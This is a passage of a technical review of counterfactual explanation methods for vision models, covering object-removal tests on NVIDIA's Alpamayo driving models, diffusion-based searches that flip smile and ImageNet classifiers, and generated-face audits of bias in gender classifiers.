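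The rankings are more consistent than chance, however. In a scene with 15 objects, close to the average, a random ranking would keep a top-three object in the top three in one other run 20% of the time, and in both other runs 4% of the time. The measured 39.7% is well above both figures. This agreement between seeds helps rule out sampling noise, but not editing artefacts, because flaws in an edited picture are present in every run. If the editor left a smear where a cyclist had been, the smear could move the path each time, and the cyclist would rank high with every seed.

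Noise could also explain some of the odder results. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. The ranking always puts some object first, just as the Honda method always named a cause. In 70.5% of scenes, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, and Panda and colleagues conclude from this that one object usually has a disproportionate influence. But the largest of 15 random numbers is often that far above their average if the distribution has a long upper tail.

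They also checked whether removing an object brought the best of the model's paths closer to the one the human driver took. It did for 1,468 of 2,975 objects, or 49.3%. The paper doesn't explain why this total is lower than 3,062. Panda and colleagues see this result as further evidence that the model processes scenes holistically. But we would also expect a share close to half if removing an object moved the path in a random direction.

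To trace the effect of a removal inside the network, they compared the activations for the original and edited pictures at the point where the language part hands over to the action expert. For about 17% of the removals, these activations hardly changed, but the accuracy of the path changed by more than the median amount. Panda and colleagues suggest that the object's influence bypassed the handover point, which is possible because the action expert can also draw on the language part's other activations. But new random numbers would produce the same pattern, because they change the path without changing the activations at the handover point.

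### One camera and one frame

Panda and colleagues blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still picture. NVIDIA warns in its model card that Alpamayo 1 was "primarily trained and only tested" with four cameras and four frames from each. A still picture can't show whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb or stepping off it.

Panda and colleagues had good reason to blank the other cameras, because the cameras' fields of view overlap and a pedestrian removed from one image might still be visible in another. But blanking cameras may itself change the model's plans a great deal. When researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, blanked the camera input, Alpamayo 1's path moved by 3.24 metres on average, seven times the figure for removing a person. The effect was probably smaller in Panda and colleagues' study, which left one camera on. Still, the model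 had much less information than it was built for, which may have made its paths more erratic. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts different numbers of cameras, so it might be a better subject for this experiment.

### The control that would separate these explanations

Panda and colleagues argue that they can attribute changes in the path to the missing object because they fill the gap photorealistically, so the edited picture still looks like an ordinary street. This avoids the problem of blacked-out regions, but the network may still respond to something other than the missing object, even if the picture looks realistic to people. Their paper reports no test of how far the path moves when nothing relevant has changed.

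A tester can run the unedited picture again with new random numbers and measure AD between the two results. Since the picture hasn't changed, any deviation must be sampling noise. With the old random numbers, the model would repeat its path and the deviation would be zero.

The tester can also use the same editor to make an edit of the same size somewhere it should not matter. For a pedestrian who covers 5,000 pixels, this might mean replacing 5,000 pixels of blank wall with more blank wall. Suppose removing a pedestrian moves the path by 0.46 metres on average. If the wall edit moves it by 0.40 metres on average, nearly all of the apparent effect comes from noise and editing. If the wall edit moves it by 0.05 metres, most of the effect comes from removing the pedestrian.

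Measuring noise means removing something that should not matter, and choosing it takes some care. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions for driving models, includes objects that look important because they are large or moving but have no effect on what the car should do, such as a vehicle that only appears close. Removing these objects is useful for finding shortcuts but is a poor measure of noise, because if the path changes, the model may be relying on the object. Removing a patch of blank wall is safer, and making several such edits in each scene is even safer.

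Starting from the same random numbers for both pictures reduces random variation in the outputs, but a control edit is still needed. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo 1 on 1,996 scenes, resetting the random numbers before every run so that identical pictures would give identical outputs. They added mild noise to the pixels, about as much as an ordinary camera sensor produces. The model's stated reason changed in 18.1% of scenes, counting even single-word changes. In 18.8% of scenes, the path moved by more than 5 metres on a measure that combines the distances at all 64 waypoints. That threshold corresponds to roughly 0.6 metres per waypoint, which is more than the average effect of removing a person in the study by Panda and colleagues.

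The noisy pictures hardly affected the model's accuracy. Its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 2.00 to 2.01 metres. So a meaningless change to the picture can make the model choose a different but equally good plan, and a study that measures only the distance between plans will count this as an effect.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a control of this kind with models that answer questions about everyday photographs. For 500 images, an image editor either removed an object or followed an instruction to change nothing. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, answered the same question each time. The table gives the average share of probability that moved from one answer to another.

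| | Editor changed nothing | Editor removed an object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered directly | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.061 |
| Model reasoned in text first | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.059 |

The removals had a real effect, about the same size in both conditions. But more than a third of the raw shift appeared without any removal when the model answered directly, and more than half when it reasoned first. Alpamayo writes its reason before it plans a path, so the second row is more relevant. An instruction to change nothing is a slightly weak control, because the editor doesn't have to invent a new background. The wall edit would test that step too.

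A signed measure, such as how much farther ahead the car planned to drive, would also help, because random changes in either direction would cancel over many runs. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, used such a measure at Uber to study how Alpamayo's text affects its path. They replaced the model's sentence with one of their own, after first testing the procedure by replacing the sentence with itself. With the random numbers fixed, the path did not change at all in any of the 24 tests, so they could be confident that the procedure itself did not alter the path. No image editor could pass such a strict test, because even an edit that people can't see changes some pixels.

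### Removing the object that the model gave as its reason

The KAIST team's study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, appeared in October 2026, three months after the one by Panda and colleagues. The team removed only the object named in the model's own text, rather than every object in turn. This test is more targeted, because that text indicates which object should matter.

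The team also kept the inputs much closer to normal. They used recordings from NVIDIA's own dataset and erased the object from every camera and every frame. Software found the object from the model's description and tracked it across frames, and people then corrected the outlines by hand. The final sets had 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA, a driving model from another group. The sets differ because the models' descriptions included different objects, even for the same scene.

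To choose an image editor, the team had five people rate samples from three removal tools on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters first judged how realistic each edited frame looked on its own, then compared it with the original.

| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited frame look real? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the background convincing? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
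| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Is the rest of the picture unchanged? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

The team chose ObjectClear, whose lead over the runner-up was largest in removing shadows and other traces of an object. Removing these matters because a shadow on an empty crossing still suggests a person. ObjectClear can change pixels outside the marked outline, so it can erase a pedestrian's shadow along with the pedestrian. The team inspected the results and discarded any that still showed signs of the removed object. In one type of failure, a vehicle had disappeared but the red glare of its tail lights remained.

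*CrimEdit* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains how a removal tool can learn to erase such traces. The tool trains on pairs of photographs of the same place, one with an object and one without. It learns to turn the first photograph into the second, which also lacks the object's shadow, so it learns to remove shadows along with objects. An ordinary inpainting model doesn't train on such pairs, and it may even fill the gap with a new object. Jeon and colleagues note that RORem also learned from pairs but clears traces only inside the marked region, which may explain its lower score for shadows.

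Human ratings can't show whether the network responds to flaws that people miss. The questions also didn't cover whether the generated background stayed the same from one frame to the next. ObjectClear edits one image at a time, but Alpamayo takes in four frames captured a tenth of a second apart, so it might process a wall that changes slightly between frames as movement.

The pedestrian may also have left a trace in the car's record of its recent motion, which the team gave the model unedited. If the human driver had already begun to brake for the pedestrian, the record would show the car slowing down, and the model might reasonably keep slowing on an empty road. Editing the record to show a steady speed would remove this trace, but someone would have to decide what the driver would have done without the pedestrian.

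### New reasons and old paths

After the removals, none of the models' new texts described the removed object as present or relevant, but the path didn't always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move to the right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move to the left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same.

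The KAIST team inspected the outputs and found cases where the text and path disagreed, but it gives only examples, so it is unclear how many of the 157 cases had this problem. In a separate check on unedited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of the 155 scenes where its generated text indicated a move left or right.

The finding that the texts always stopped mentioning the removed object also needs a comparison. The reason given in some texts would have changed after any edit, as happened when Priyadershi and Frtunikj added mild noise. Removing an object of similar size that the text had not mentioned would show how often this happens. The team did pair the runs by random seed, and compared the effects of removal with the effect of blanking each model's cameras. Blanking the cameras shows how far the path moves when the model cannot see the road, but not how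 far it moves after an irrelevant edit.

Alpamayo's text has some influence on its path. When the KAIST team rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's text to give a different decision, without changing the images, the path moved 0.64 metres more than when they only reworded the text. This was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. When Nguyen and colleagues told the same model that there was a pedestrian ahead on an empty simulated road, it planned to travel 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds. They caution that the simulator's unfamiliar graphics may have made the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

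Another way to compare a street with and without a pedestrian is to start from an empty road and add one. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) inserted 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real recordings, directly in the path of the recording car. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow were changed, in every camera and frame the model used. The image without the pedestrian is the original photograph, so there is no need to guess what a removed pedestrian was hiding. The inserted objects are artificial, but an ordinary object detector recognised 99.3% of them in the front camera's images.

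They also tested whether the planned path would hit the object, which avoided the problem of distances without direction. In the most favourable case, a pedestrian stood where the car's front bumper would be in two seconds. Seeing the pedestrian raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 36 percentage points, but 62% of its plans still ended in a collision. For the newer Alpamayo 2, the improvement was only 16 points. Both models usually recognised the inserted pedestrians in their text but mostly failed to avoid them. This is stronger evidence for the KAIST team's observation that the text can respond correctly to a change in the scene while the path does not.

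## Smile and object classifiers: finding the smallest change that flips the answer

A person chooses the change when inserting a pedestrian into a street scene, but finding the smallest change that flips a model's answer requires a search. Researchers mostly develop such searches on simpler models than Alpamayo. One standard test case is a classifier that decides whether a face is smiling, or whether it is young or old. It is trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with such attributes. Another test case is an ImageNet classifier, where the search must change the answer from one kind of object to a similar one, such as from a sorrel (a chestnut horse) to a zebra.

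### Swapping regions between two photographs

The search needs a source of plausible changes. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took them from a second photograph. Suppose a network labels a bird "crested auklet" and someone asks why it didn't answer "red-faced cormorant". The program takes a photograph that the network labels as a cormorant. It then looks for the fewest regions it could swap from that photograph into the auklet photograph to change the network's answer.

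The replacement happens inside the network. Its early layers turn a picture $I$ into a grid of cells $F(I)$, each holding a list of numbers about one region, and its later layers turn the grid into scores. With $I'$ as the second photograph, the mixed grid is

$$F^{*} = (1 - a) \circ F(I) + a \circ P\,F(I'),$$

where $a$ is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the rest, and $P$ sets which cell of the second picture goes where. A 7 × 7 grid allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps. The program tries them all, keeps the one that raises the target score most, and repeats until the answer changes. On photographs of 200 bird species, this took 5.3 swaps on average when the two species were similar and 7.4 when the program picked the second species at random.

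The viewer sees the paired regions outlined in the two photographs, sometimes with a composite that pastes one region over the other. But the network only ran on the mixed grid, so the composite isn't a true counterfactual image, and the network might not label it a cormorant. Nearly all the regions lay on the birds, but only 20% of the pairs showed the same body part. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

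Goyal and colleagues then tested whether the outlined regions help people learn to tell bird species apart. In each session, a participant practised on nine pictures of two species and then classified five more from memory. The sessions differed only in the feedback participants received after a mistake during practice.

| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | 71.1% |
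| The same, with a heat map | 74.3% |
| The same, with matching regions outlined | 78.8% |

The evidence for a benefit is weak. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, did better with outlined regions than with plain feedback (87% confidence) or heat maps (51%), but researchers usually ask for 95%. Nine people without that background also improved, from 61.7% to 72.4%. But the experiment measured what people learned about birds, and someone can learn to recognise a cormorant without learning what the network relies on.

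### Changes too small to see

A search can also change the pixels directly, following the classifier's gradient. The simplest version takes a single step,

$$x' = x - \eta \; \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \ell(f(x), y')\big),$$

which moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount $\eta$, whichever lowers the loss for the target label $y'$. A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 such values. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a smile score is a weighted sum of them, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and weights of 0.01 in size. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, raises the score by $49{,}152 \times 0.01 / 255 \approx 1.9$. If the score started at −1, the probability of "smiling" would rise from 27% to about 72%, and nobody would see a difference.

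The result is an adversarial example. It solves the smallest-change problem as formulated, but the viewer learns nothing from it.

Researchers disagree about how adversarial examples relate to counterfactual explanations. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that the two have fundamentally different purposes. An adversarial example is meant to fool the model and exploits features meaningless to people, while a counterfactual explanation should change something people can name.

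Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, note that adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations both aim to flip a label with a small change, and distinguish them by what people perceive. They point out that the same attack produces visible, meaningful changes when it targets a classifier trained to resist attacks. They also cite work by Ilyas and others, who trained a network on attacked pictures labelled with the attack's target class. The labels looked wrong to people, but the network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the objects.

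This second view is more convincing for someone who wants to know how a classifier works. If invisible patterns can flip a smile classifier, a method that only shows neat changes around the mouth leaves out a fact about that classifier. Retraining the classifier to resist attacks would make the changes readable, but they would then describe a different model, often a less accurate one.

### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

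Most recent methods keep the changes readable with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The constant $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the picture gradually disappears. The model learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. It can then produce new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

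To find a counterfactual image, the program adds just enough noise to a real face to hide the details while keeping the general layout. It then removes the noise step by step. At each step it also shifts the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's score for "smiling", while a penalty on distance from the original limits the change. The diffusion model steers the result towards pictures like those it was trained on, which tends to remove the fine patterns that adversarial examples depend on.

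The classifier learned from clean pictures, so its scores and gradients are unreliable on a half-noisy face. A classifier trained on noisy pictures would give better guidance, but the result would explain that classifier instead of the original.

DiME, which Jeanneret's team published in 2022, gets around this by removing all the remaining noise from a copy of the image at every step. It runs the classifier on the clean copy and uses the gradient to guide one step of the noisy version. Starting from step 60, DiME needs $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps to produce one counterfactual image.

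DVCE, from the same year, estimates the clean picture in a single step, which is much faster. It stabilises the guidance by following the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist attacks, and adjusting that gradient to stay within a fixed angle of the original classifier's. This makes the changes easier to read, but they also depend on the second classifier.

ACE, the method that Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with an ordinary adversarial attack and puts a filter in front of the classifier:

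$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(F_\tau(x')), y'\big) + \lambda \, d(x', x).$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise, typically 5 steps out of 50, then removes it with the diffusion model. Since this erases most fine patterns, the attack has to make changes that survive the filter. A second stage marks the areas that changed most and redraws them, leaving the rest of the original image unchanged.

### Scores for realism and closeness

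Alongside the flip rate, researchers report scores for realism and closeness. The usual one for realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A separate network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those lists between two sets of pictures:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

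A lower FID is better, so a method that returned every picture unchanged would score 0. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed this bias, which arises because most pixels of a counterfactual image come from the original. Their corrected version, sFID, compares altered versions of one half of the photographs with the unaltered other half. The correction can reverse a ranking. On an age classifier, one version of ACE beat DiME on FID (16.4 against 18.7) but narrowly lost on sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

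LPIPS measures how different two images are by comparing a network's activations on them, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. A low value between the original and the counterfactual means they look alike. The papers on ACE and MaskDiME use LPIPS to measure variety among several counterfactuals of the same face, so a high value is good. DiME scores best partly because it alters backgrounds that have nothing to do with the smile. To measure closeness to the original, these papers check whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person and count how many labelled attributes have changed.

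An invisible adversarial change would probably score very well on most of these metrics, because it flips the label, barely alters the statistics behind FID, and leaves the person recognisable.

### Faster searches in 2026

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) replaced DiME's inner loop with a one-step estimate of the clean picture. For a smile classifier, this change alone cut the flip rate from 97.2% to 55.2% and worsened FID from 3.17 to 95.76. Making the guidance eight times stronger brought the flip rate to 100%, but the pictures still contained visible artefacts. The method therefore also limits which pixels can change. At every step, it selects the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive (the top 5% for a smile) and confines the edit to a slightly enlarged area around them. FID fell to 0.71, and the method ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

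*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, drops the gradual removal of noise. It keeps the picture at one noise level, a mixture of 60% picture and 40% noise, and adjusts it up to 15 times. A generator trained to produce a clean picture in one step supplies the classifier's input. The search stops once the target label reaches a probability of 85%, to avoid changing more than a confident flip requires. Without this rule, FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 on higher-resolution faces. With half as much noise, only 87.3% of the labels flipped, and with twice as much, FID rose to 12.6.

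The team's other method of 2026 works on a compressed code of the picture. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, studied how often the classifier and the generator pull in opposite directions. The generator supplies a direction $v$ that leads towards a natural picture, and the classifier a push $u$ towards the target label. When the two conflict, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the part that opposes $v$. The share it removes is

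$$\beta = \min\left(1, \; \frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5}\right).$$

For example, if the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, CLEAR removes 40% of the opposing part. Across five tasks, it kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part overall. Keeping all of it made the pictures less natural, and removing all of it lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

The methods in the table were tested on the same smile classifier and the same ImageNet classifier, so their scores are comparable. The faces come from CelebA-HQ, the higher-resolution version of CelebA. RCSB, a method from 2025, changes only a region of the image that is fixed in advance.

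| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: FID | Smile: sFID | Sorrel/zebra: flip rate | Sorrel/zebra: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.0% | 222.9 |
| DVCE | – | – | – | 57.8% | 33.1 |
| ACE | at least 95% | 3.21 | 20.2 | 47.0% | 84.5 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 20.0 | 94.7% | 8.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 18.1 | 99.7% | 32.5 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 | – | – |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 17.4 | 99.9% | 24.3 |

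For smiles, the 2026 methods perform so similarly that the choice between them hardly matters. FiRe has the lower FID, and CLEAR has the lower sFID. The methods differ more on ImageNet, where turning a horse into a zebra requires changing most of the animal. DiME never succeeded at this. RCSB still produces the most realistic images by a wide margin, although it fails on about one in twenty images.

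The 2026 methods are also fast enough for large surveys of a classifier's behaviour. FiRe produced 1,000 altered faces in just over six minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. But FiRe first needs a generator trained on similar pictures. Training the one for CelebA took 20 hours on four processors.

### Flips that a copy of the classifier does not share

None of these scores shows whether a flip came from the visible change or from faint adversarial patterns that the generator failed to filter out. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) tests this with a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the original's decisions. A real change of hair colour should flip both classifiers, but an adversarial pattern should flip only the original, because such patterns usually exploit the exact weights of one network.

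One test used a classifier for blond hair whose training pictures strongly linked hair colour to sex. Only 26.5% of ACE's pictures and 20.0% of DiME's flipped the answers of both the classifier and its copy. On simple drawings of a square, where background brightness was the shortcut, none of ACE's did. Some of the failed pictures may not have flipped even the original classifier's answer, but a method that flips a smile classifier's answer on nearly every picture can evidently do much worse on another classifier.

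The result varies widely by task. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, ran a similar check and found that 98.0% of ACE's successful flips on a smile classifier also flipped the copy, compared with 73.3% on a hair-colour classifier. A smile is a small, local change, so the search may be less likely to use hidden patterns.

SCE-LITE-HQ, their own method, also uses the copy during the search. It trains a stand-in for the classifier with smoother gradients and follows those instead of the original's. It also replaces the specially trained generator with Stable Diffusion 3, a ready-made image generator, so it can work on faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. On the hair-colour classifier, 44.4% of the flips found with the original's gradients also flipped the copy's answer, compared with 86.7% of those found with the stand-in's gradients.

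This comparison favours SCE-LITE-HQ, because Zeid and Bender trained the copy that judges the pictures in much the same way as the stand-in that guides the search. The stand-in also introduces the opposite risk, that a picture flips the copy but not the classifier in question. On the smile classifier, every picture that flipped the original also flipped the copy, but only 71.0% of all pictures flipped the copy. The original therefore changed its answer for at most 71% of them, far below the rates in the table above. (The classifiers differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

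### Changes that the generator adds

An edited picture can change the answers of both the classifier and its copy and still mislead, because some of the visible changes may not have helped change those answers. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the diffusion filter could alter a person's hairstyle during a search for a smile, and they added ACE's second stage to undo such changes. The masks in MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR limit irrelevant changes only outside the marked area. If a generator has learned that smiling people have narrowed eyes, it may narrow the eyes as well as widen the mouth, even if the classifier responds only to the mouth.

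One standard score measures whether attributes change together as they do in the training data. A method can therefore improve its score by adding a change that usually accompanies a smile, even if that change doesn't affect the classifier's output.

The generator's influence is especially clear in C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues. It builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model, and a user changes the picture by switching "smiling" from 0 to 1. The layer also predicts the concepts, so the method needs no separate classifier that works on noisy pictures. The resulting pictures mainly show what the generator has learned about smiling, which may differ from what a separately trained classifier has learned.

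Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. A separate classifier labelled the pictures as bearded 74.8% of the time for a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes, often with obvious artefacts, and 1.3% of the time for C-VCE. They regard C-VCE's low rate as a strength, since it follows the correlations in its training data. But Parafita and Vitrià wanted to know how a classifier would respond to a woman's face with a beard, and C-VCE rarely produces such a picture. Tests for bias often require unusual combinations like this one.

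The same doubt applies to a finding by Zeid and Bender. At high resolution, SCE-LITE-HQ changed people's eye colour as well as their hair when it targeted a blond-hair classifier. They take this as evidence that the method identified blue eyes as a confounding attribute. They may be right, but a generator trained on photographs will also have learned that blond people often have blue eyes, and it could have changed the eyes for that reason. Changing only the eyes and running the classifier again would show whether eye colour affects its output.

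Jeanneret and colleagues ran this kind of check on real people. Many of ACE's pictures that turned "young" into "old" had a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, in the same setting, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other pictures suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. They photographed too few people to measure how often the classifier makes these mistakes, but the photographs didn't depend on a generator.

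### Counterfactual images against ordinary examples

OCTET's user study left open whether extra ordinary pictures would have helped people as much as counterfactual images did. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, had already compared the two with 240 participants. They generated pictures of invented animals and controlled which attributes were linked to the label, so they knew which attributes the network relied on. Participants had to identify them.

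Participants given only the simplest aid, a selection of ordinary pictures with the network's predictions, did better than those given concept-based explanations and about as well overall as those shown counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did help people identify some attributes more accurately.

The counterfactual images in this study came from an invertible network, which can run backwards from its internal numbers to a picture. No separate generator could have added its own biases, so such biases can't explain why the advantage was so small. However, diffusion models produce different pictures, and the comparisons of MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR rest on computed scores and selected examples. Giving one group of people pictures from these methods and another group the same number of ordinary labelled photographs would show whether the improvements in FID affect what people learn.

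## Face classifiers tested for bias by changing one attribute

Jeanneret and colleagues found that red make-up could make a smile classifier more confident, but they photographed too few people to measure how often the classifier made such mistakes. To check a classifier for bias, an auditor needs to know how often changing only a person's apparent gender, skin tone or age would change the label.

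Nobody can photograph the same person with a different skin colour, so auditors usually compare error rates between groups of people. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a set of portraits balanced by gender and skin colour. Three commercial systems that label faces as male or female made far more errors on its dark-skinned women than on any other group. But in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out that the groups also differed in hairstyle. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, and very few of the men had long hair.

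Suppose, for example, that a classifier ignores skin colour but mislabels 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women. If 5% of the light-skinned women and 70% of the dark-skinned women have short hair, its error rate is $0.05 \times 20 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.9\%$ for light-skinned women and $0.70 \times 20 + 0.30 \times 2 = 14.6\%$ for dark-skinned women. An auditor who saw that the second rate was five times the first could easily blame skin colour. Pose, lighting and make-up can cause the same mistake, and collecting more photographs won't help if they have the same correlations.

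### Adding lipstick to a generated face

In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile classifier on faces they could alter. They trained a generative model $G$ on CelebA to turn a latent code $z$ of 128 random numbers into a face, and an encoder to estimate the code of an existing photograph. They used the codes of 800 faces with lipstick and 800 without to find a direction $d$ for lipstick, much as TCAV finds its concept directions, and scaled it to length 1.

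Instead of measuring only a slope, as TCAV does, Denton and colleagues generated the altered face $G(z + d)$ and ran the classifier $f$ on it. The average effect is

$$S(d) = E_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big].$$

They also counted how often the label flipped in each direction.

| Change to the face | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
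| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |

Moving along the lipstick direction flipped the label for about one in six of the faces that the classifier had labelled "not smiling". Random disturbance probably doesn't explain this, because make-up and facial hair pushed the labels opposite ways. The classifier's errors on real photographs follow the same pattern. Among people who weren't smiling, it labelled 17.5% of those with lipstick as smiling, compared with 12.1% of those without. The generator can't have caused these errors, though people who wear lipstick may differ from others in many ways.

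It is less certain that lipstick itself caused the flips, because attributes that occur together in CelebA tend to change together in the generator. Denton and colleagues reduced this problem by including equal shares of smiling faces in the two sets used to find each direction, and by balancing the dataset's "male" label. Even so, moving along the heavy make-up direction sometimes removed a beard or changed the hair, so those changes may account for part of the 12.4%. The direction for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, and Denton and colleagues concluded that it gave no meaningful evidence of bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* makes the related objection that the latent codes don't correspond directly to named attributes.

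Denton and colleagues decided not to alter faces along the "male" direction. CelebA's label has only two values and reflects how Hollywood celebrities look, so they feared that the results would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They also cite critics who object to switching a person's race or gender while keeping everything else the same, because these are social categories and not separate features of a person. An audit of an image classifier can partly avoid this objection, since the classifier receives only a picture and the auditor changes only what is visible in it. But the result is then about visible features such as beards and lipstick, and a conclusion about men and women requires further argument.

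A flipped label shows only that the classifier is sensitive to the change. Calling this a bias also requires a view of what the label should depend on. This is fairly easy to decide for smiles, because a smile detector should respond to the person's expression. Adding lipstick without changing the expression therefore shouldn't change the label.

### Eight versions of each face

Balakrishnan and colleagues used generated faces to test whether skin colour caused classifiers' errors on dark-skinned women. For each of 1,000 starting points, they generated eight versions of a face, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They kept other features as similar as they could.

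They began by having people rate 5,000 generated faces, and used the ratings to find a direction $n_j$ for each attribute. These directions overlap. If the directions for short hair and male appearance have a cosine of 0.4, for example, moving one unit towards short hair also moves the face 0.4 units towards male. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore replaced each $n_j$ with a direction $v_j$ at right angles to all the other attributes' directions:

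$$v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \quad \text{for all } k \neq j.$$

Before this correction, shortening the hair made faces look more masculine. Afterwards, the effect was much weaker.

To check whether the edits had worked, they had five people rate every image for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up, smiling and realism. Including those for the 5,000 initial faces, the 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost a little over $6,000, at 1.2 cents each. The raters' answers replaced the intended attributes, so a face meant to be a woman's counted as a man's if the raters saw a man. Removing children, teenagers, unrealistic faces and faces with ambiguous attributes left 5,335 images.

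An "error" in this study is therefore a disagreement with casual observers about how a face looks, since the faces don't belong to real people whose gender could be checked. The raters mostly agreed with one another, but that could be because they shared a stereotype. If they tended to see short-haired women as men, a classifier that did the same would often be counted as correct, and the study would understate the effect of hair length.

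Researchers can also use the ratings to correct for unintended changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, as White and colleagues did for X-rays, to estimate how each rated attribute affects the chance of an error when the others are held fixed. The regression assumes that these effects are additive, which Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge is untrue.

### Where the experiment and the photographs disagree

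The study tested two research classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On the parliamentary portraits, both made many more errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had, but the results on the generated faces were different.

| | Portraits | Matched generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | more errors on women | more errors on women |
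| Skin colour | most errors on dark-skinned women | negligible effect |
| Hair length | too few people in some groups to tell | more errors on short-haired women |
| Suggested additions to the training data | dark-skinned women | short-haired women and long-haired men of all races |

Age, facial hair and make-up also affected the errors on generated faces. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that skin colour and hair length are correlated in the portraits but not in the matched faces, as in the invented example.

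This doesn't make the portrait results wrong. If dark-skinned women in some population often have short hair, the classifier will fail them more often, whatever the cause. Error rates on real people show which people the classifier fails most often, provided that the photographs represent the people it will be used on. The experiment is more useful for deciding what to fix. But some of the fixes it suggests have weak support, because hair length made almost no difference to errors on men. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that longer hair would have caused more errors if the generator hadn't often added a beard too.

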